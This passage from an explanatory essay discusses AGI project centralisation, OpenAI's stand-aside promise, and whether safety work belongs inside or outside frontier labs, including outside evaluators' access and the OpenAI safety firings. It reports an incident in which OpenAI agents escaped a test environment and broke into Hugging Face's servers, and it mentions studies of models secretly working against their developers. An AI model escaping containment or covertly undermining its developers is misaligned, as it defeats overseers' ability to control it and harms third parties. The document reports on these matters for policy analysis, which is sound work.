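The analysis also assumes that governments can use regulation to prevent the worst of the racing between Western companies. Two years later, this looks less likely, since the new state laws don't limit the speed of development. Forethought listed weak regulation among the main ways its conclusion could be wrong. The conclusion could also be wrong if only a single project could be made secure enough, or if China couldn't speed up much in response.

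Some people support a single project because they expect rising costs to lead to one anyway. Forethought replies that high costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both cover their costs. Governments can also get involved through contracts and partnerships, without taking over.

Forethought is more confident that the number of projects matters less than how well they are designed and regulated. A well-designed single project could be much better than a reckless race, but an unaccountable monopoly could be much worse than several well-regulated companies. Both good outcomes depend on a competent government, so a country that would regulate several companies badly would probably run a single project badly too.

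### The case for one national or international project

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, its rivals have good reason to go to war to prevent that. A race would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI and would undermine democracy in the winning country. Katzke and Futerman consider the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement.

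An international project could avoid some of these problems. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), probably the strongest case for one, tentatively favours a coalition of democracies over private development with regulation. A project with even a brief monopoly could pause for a few months at the most dangerous stages without being overtaken. It could also develop safer uses first, ban some dangerous ones and protect its models more easily.

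The proposal copies Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions. Major decisions, such as whether to release model weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least some of its allies.

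The project would place half its computing power abroad and give the leaders of every founding country switches that could shut down the data centres, to stop the United States from taking over the project once it had AGI. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would receive a share of the profits and cheap access to AI.

The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would probably bring AGI sooner. The note's author accepts this, preferring more control during the final stages to more time before them. People who think safety research needs many more years may see the earlier arrival as a serious flaw.

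The author also worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. The author has become more hesitant since the first draft, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. Members might also be unable to control what they had created. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as one condition for relaxing an international limit on AI. It cautions that the project would need cooperation that may be unprecedented and could become powerful compared with any single member country.

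Other proposals differ mainly in who would hold the power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, and acknowledges that this would concentrate power "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to one or more companies with shareholders around the world, under rules set by a government. This would spread the profits more widely but wouldn't necessarily give small shareholders much say over what the AI does.

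The idea has also reached the wider political debate. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds to such calls by saying that every major technological revolution has produced demands for central control.

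### Stepping aside for a more careful rival

A developer can reduce the number of competitors without government help if it stops competing and assists a more careful rival. OpenAI promised to do this in its 2018 Charter because it feared a race late in AI development that left no time for safety precautions. The rival had to be "value-aligned" as well as careful, and OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements. It gave one example of a trigger, a rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

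OpenAI later presented the promise as a reason to trust the company. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the promise, along with the cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give OpenAI good incentives.

It is unclear whether the promise still applies. The Charter, which contains it, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which set out the company's approach in April, does not repeat it. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which sounds more like a joint pause than a merger. He also wants to prevent "a small handful of companies" from controlling superintelligence, and a merger between leading developers would make that harder. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November, which Constantin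 reported, would apply to developers that continued to compete.

Even if OpenAI wanted to keep the promise, it would struggle to apply it when several developers are nearly level. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have an 80 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. If "success" means building AGI at all, all three meet the condition, and each could expect the others to step aside. If it means building AGI first, each has at most about a one-in-three chance, so none meets the condition. The promise makes more sense when one project is clearly ahead, as DeepMind seemed to be when OpenAI began.

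The definition of AGI is also a problem. In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If they were right, the time to step aside had come or passed, yet OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google.

The developers would also have to agree on which of them is the most careful. The Charter doesn't provide for an outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether a rival deserved its help, and companies tend to rate their own safety highly. The three leaders' safety grades are too close to give any of them an overwhelming reason to defer to another. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. By that standard, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that none of its rivals deserved its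 help.

More candidates make the decision even harder. If OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google would face one stronger competitor instead of two. It might give up on winning or look for a partner of its own. Developers could also help different rivals and form two large alliances that race as hard as the separate companies did. The developers six months behind would carry on, so the merger might do little to reduce the number of organisations able to cause a catastrophe.

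Keeping the promise would also cost far more now than in 2018, when OpenAI was still a non-profit. Desmarais reports that Anthropic's valuation had reached $800 billion by April 2026, about the same as OpenAI's. Investors would resist handing a business that valuable to a competitor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the promise in its case for collaboration and notes that developers also worry about antitrust law.

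A more practical promise would specify how to measure which developer is ahead, who judges their safeguards and what kind of help the other must give. For example, two developers could let an outside evaluator choose between them, and the one not chosen could lend staff and computing power for a year while halting its own capability research. A developer well behind the frontier could more easily make such a promise, since it has less to lose and can see who is ahead. But its departure would do little to reduce race pressure among the leaders, so most of the benefit would have to come from the staff and computing power it lent to a rival's safety work.

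## What can safety-minded actors achieve without building frontier models?

People who decide not to build frontier AI can refuse to found or fund a frontier developer, refuse to work at one, do safety work from outside, or campaign for a halt. Refusing only withholds money, labour or ideas, while outside safety work and campaigning are meant to change what existing developers do. Many people combine these, for example by turning down a job at a developer and joining a research institute. But some options can be awkward to combine. An evaluator who publicly campaigned for a halt, for instance, might lose the access to companies that the work requires.

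How much founders and funders achieve by refusing to start or fund a new developer depends on how many developers already exist. In the earlier illustration, a careful newcomer raised the overall risk when it joined two teams but lowered it when it joined ten, so staying out helped only in the first case. A funder's refusal also matters less if other investors would supply the money anyway.

### The moral case for refusing

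The moral case for abstaining does not depend on how much abstaining would achieve. If it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, it is equally wrong no matter how many other developers are already doing so or how easily a company could replace an employee who refused to take part.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on whether to work at a frontier company, applies similar reasoning to the whole industry. It argues that no developer has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people. It also argues that building an aligned superintelligence would take far more resources than building one that merely works, yet the leading companies put most of their resources into the latter. Because nobody knows at what point larger models become catastrophic, the essay calls all of this work "net irresponsible".

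Someone who thinks a careful developer reduces the total danger will reject the premise that building is wrong. The moral case against building also leaves open what counts as taking part. An engineer who trains frontier models clearly takes part, but it is harder to say whether a security specialist who protects models from theft does, or an outside evaluator whose report reassures regulators. Some critics of safety teams think their work mainly makes companies look safer than they are, so that governments leave the companies alone. If so, working on safety doesn't by itself mean that someone isn't taking part.

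### Influence on one developer or on all of them

The argument from consequences depends much more on the number of developers. Suppose again that ten developers each carry an independent 5 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 40.1 per cent. A very influential insider cuts one developer's risk by a fifth, from 5 to 4 per cent, which lowers the total by 0.63 percentage points. An outsider whose work cuts every developer's risk by only a fiftieth, from 5 to 4.9 per cent, lowers the total by the same amount. With three developers, the insider lowers the total by 0.90 points and the outsider by only 0.27.

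More generally, let x be the proportion by which the insider cuts one developer's risk, n the number of developers, and a the share of them that adopt the outsider's work. The outsider matches the insider by cutting each adopter's risk by about

$$y = \frac{x}{an}$$

If only half of the ten developers adopt the work, the outsider has to cut their risk by 4 per cent instead of 2.

The developers that don't adopt it are likely to be the careless ones, which makes matters worse. If five careful developers each carry a 2 per cent risk and five careless ones each carry an 8 per cent risk, the combined risk is 40.4 per cent.

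| Change | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|
| An insider cuts one careful developer's risk by a fifth | 0.24 points |
| An insider cuts one careless developer's risk by a fifth | 1.04 points |
| Outside work cuts all ten developers' risk by a fiftieth | 0.64 points |
| Outside work does the same, but only careful developers adopt it | 0.12 points |

Safety work done outside frontier developers loses about four fifths of its value if the careless developers ignore it. A slow or expensive precaution could even do harm, because the careful developers that adopt it may fall behind. Cheap techniques that also improve the product are therefore more likely to spread to the careless developers, which need them most.

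By these figures, an insider should look for a job at a careless developer. 80,000 Hours instead advises people worried about catastrophe to prefer companies that acknowledge the risk and have teams working on it. Both can be right, since a careless company is less likely to listen to an insider. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for securing powerful systems against theft, which it guesses is useful however responsible the company is.

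Insiders can also publish their research, so the distinction between working inside and outside a developer is less sharp than the calculation implies. They have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues, so they may produce more research worth publishing. But *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that a company may bind its researchers not to take important alignment insights elsewhere. In that case, an insider's discovery reaches only one developer in ten, as the calculation assumes. Safety research can also speed up AI, whether people do it inside or outside a developer. For example, 80,000 Hours notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, made models easier to control and arguably accelerated the whole field.

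A law can apply to developers that would ignore research. If a law halved every developer's 5 per cent risk, the total risk would fall from 40.1 to 22.4 per cent. A campaign that raised the chance of such a law by about 3.5 percentage points would do as much expected good as the influential insider. One campaigner is very unlikely to manage that, but a few hundred might. The same calculation applies to campaigning for a halt, which would have a larger benefit but probably a smaller chance of success.

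80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* argues that public messaging about AI may be unusually effective for a short time, because opinion hasn't yet divided along party lines and established interest groups have little influence over it. The response to Jacob Coxon's resignation letter supports this. But the letter was influential partly because Coxon had worked at two frontier developers, so its success is also some evidence that working at one makes a person's later public messaging more effective.

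### What outside evaluators can see

Outsiders can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, so UK AISI could measure the hacking skills of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A safety-minded British researcher would have little chance of influencing either company from inside. But such tests cover only finished models and come too late to stop an open-weight release.

Evaluators need a developer's consent to study its training or unreleased models. METR has obtained more such consent than any other group. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, METR ran a pilot study in those months with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Few employees of one of these companies could also have examined the other three.

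In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support this. METR (2026) later issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines it described. This is a modest success, since changing a document is much easier than changing how a company trains its models.

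In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied entirely on the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing.

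METR's access then improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to get employee-level access. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto and can now demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

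For METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, broader rules let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently. Inside access still mattered, because private data let METR question Anthropic's judgement about its own warning threshold.

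METR's independence is another concern. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment, but that Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor with ties as close as some of these.

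A larger budget would solve only part of this. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a deeper problem, which is that auditors normally check claims against an accepted method, and nobody has one for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Until there is one, an evaluator's verdict is largely a judgement. Other experts need the evidence to challenge it, so redactions do the most damage in this situation.

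### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a swarm of its agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

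OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details.

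The three researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's newest model to the press and said they feared the company would use their dismissal to justify restricting outside auditors.

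Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has given no details that anyone could check. A company may have good reason to punish people for mishandling secrets, even if they meant well. But the effect on other employees may be the same whichever account is right. The letter describes colleagues as afraid to speak, and people who fear for their jobs are less likely to tell an evaluator where to look.

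OpenAI has continued working with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

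These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | If staff without prior approval make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
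| Commenting on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is valuable even though it doesn't keep Altman's promise, since nobody forced OpenAI to set it up.

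### Whether to work at a frontier developer

80,000 Hours' recommendation on working at frontier companies is "it's complicated". It thinks jobs in alignment research, safety policy and security can be among the best ways to reduce the risk, even at a company that makes things worse overall. It advises people to avoid most other jobs, including sales and fundraising, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want it to win, because these jobs mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI sooner.

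80,000 Hours warns that colleagues who believe in the company can gradually change a recruit's mind, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Owning shares in the company can also put off later employers that value independence, such as governments and evaluators. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours advises people to keep friends outside the company and always be ready to quit. It also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

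*Several promising software engineers have asked me* objects that one more safety researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, even one who resists the company's incentives. This is a fair reason not to expect a large effect from one person, but it applies to researchers outside the company too. The essay's stronger point is that a safety researcher may contribute effort and credibility to a company whose main activity is dangerous.

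Another worry is that general advice to join frontier companies sends people to several rivals at once. Suppose 30 engineers follow the advice and work on making models more capable, ten at each of the three leading companies. No company gains on the others, but all three move faster. 80,000 Hours argues that a faster, unusually responsible company could keep less careful ones from causing problems, but this works only if the recruits agree on which company that is.

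The worry applies much less to safety and security staff. Spreading 30 security specialists over three developers is probably better than sending them all to one, because each developer has its own models to protect and each extra specialist at the same developer helps less. So advisers can reasonably encourage safety staff to join many different companies while discouraging engineers from spreading out in the same way.

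### Leaving the decisions to others

The most serious objection to abstaining is that AI companies will keep making dangerous decisions, and if careful people stay away, only careless people will make them. Nobody inside will argue for another month of testing, help an evaluator find the important records or warn the public. A few careful people can matter a great deal when only three developers are at the frontier.

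In a crowded field, however, one person's absence changes little. Suppose that 500 people at one of ten developers have some say over safety, and 100 of them are careful. If one careful person leaves and nobody takes the job, the careful share falls from 20 to 19.8 per cent, and nothing changes at the other nine developers. But if all 100 leave, the share falls to zero. An individual can therefore accept this reply more easily than an organisation that advises hundreds of people, or a movement that asks all careful people to stay out.

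The objection also assumes that careful insiders can influence decisions. OpenAI created a team to work on aligning superintelligence in 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. The team never received it, according to reports cited by 80,000 Hours. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left, and disbanded a successor in February 2026 after 16 months, according to the news site TNW. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Careful people worked at OpenAI throughout this period, but they had much less control than their job titles implied.

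If one person joining or leaving a frontier company changes little, what they would do elsewhere matters more. Jade Leung, who used to lead governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of UK AISI, which tests models from many developers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have shaped the debate about pacing AI development. 80,000 Hours cites both as examples of how people can use experience from a frontier company. Both now work on problems that concern every developer, though they might have had fewer opportunities to do so without that experience.
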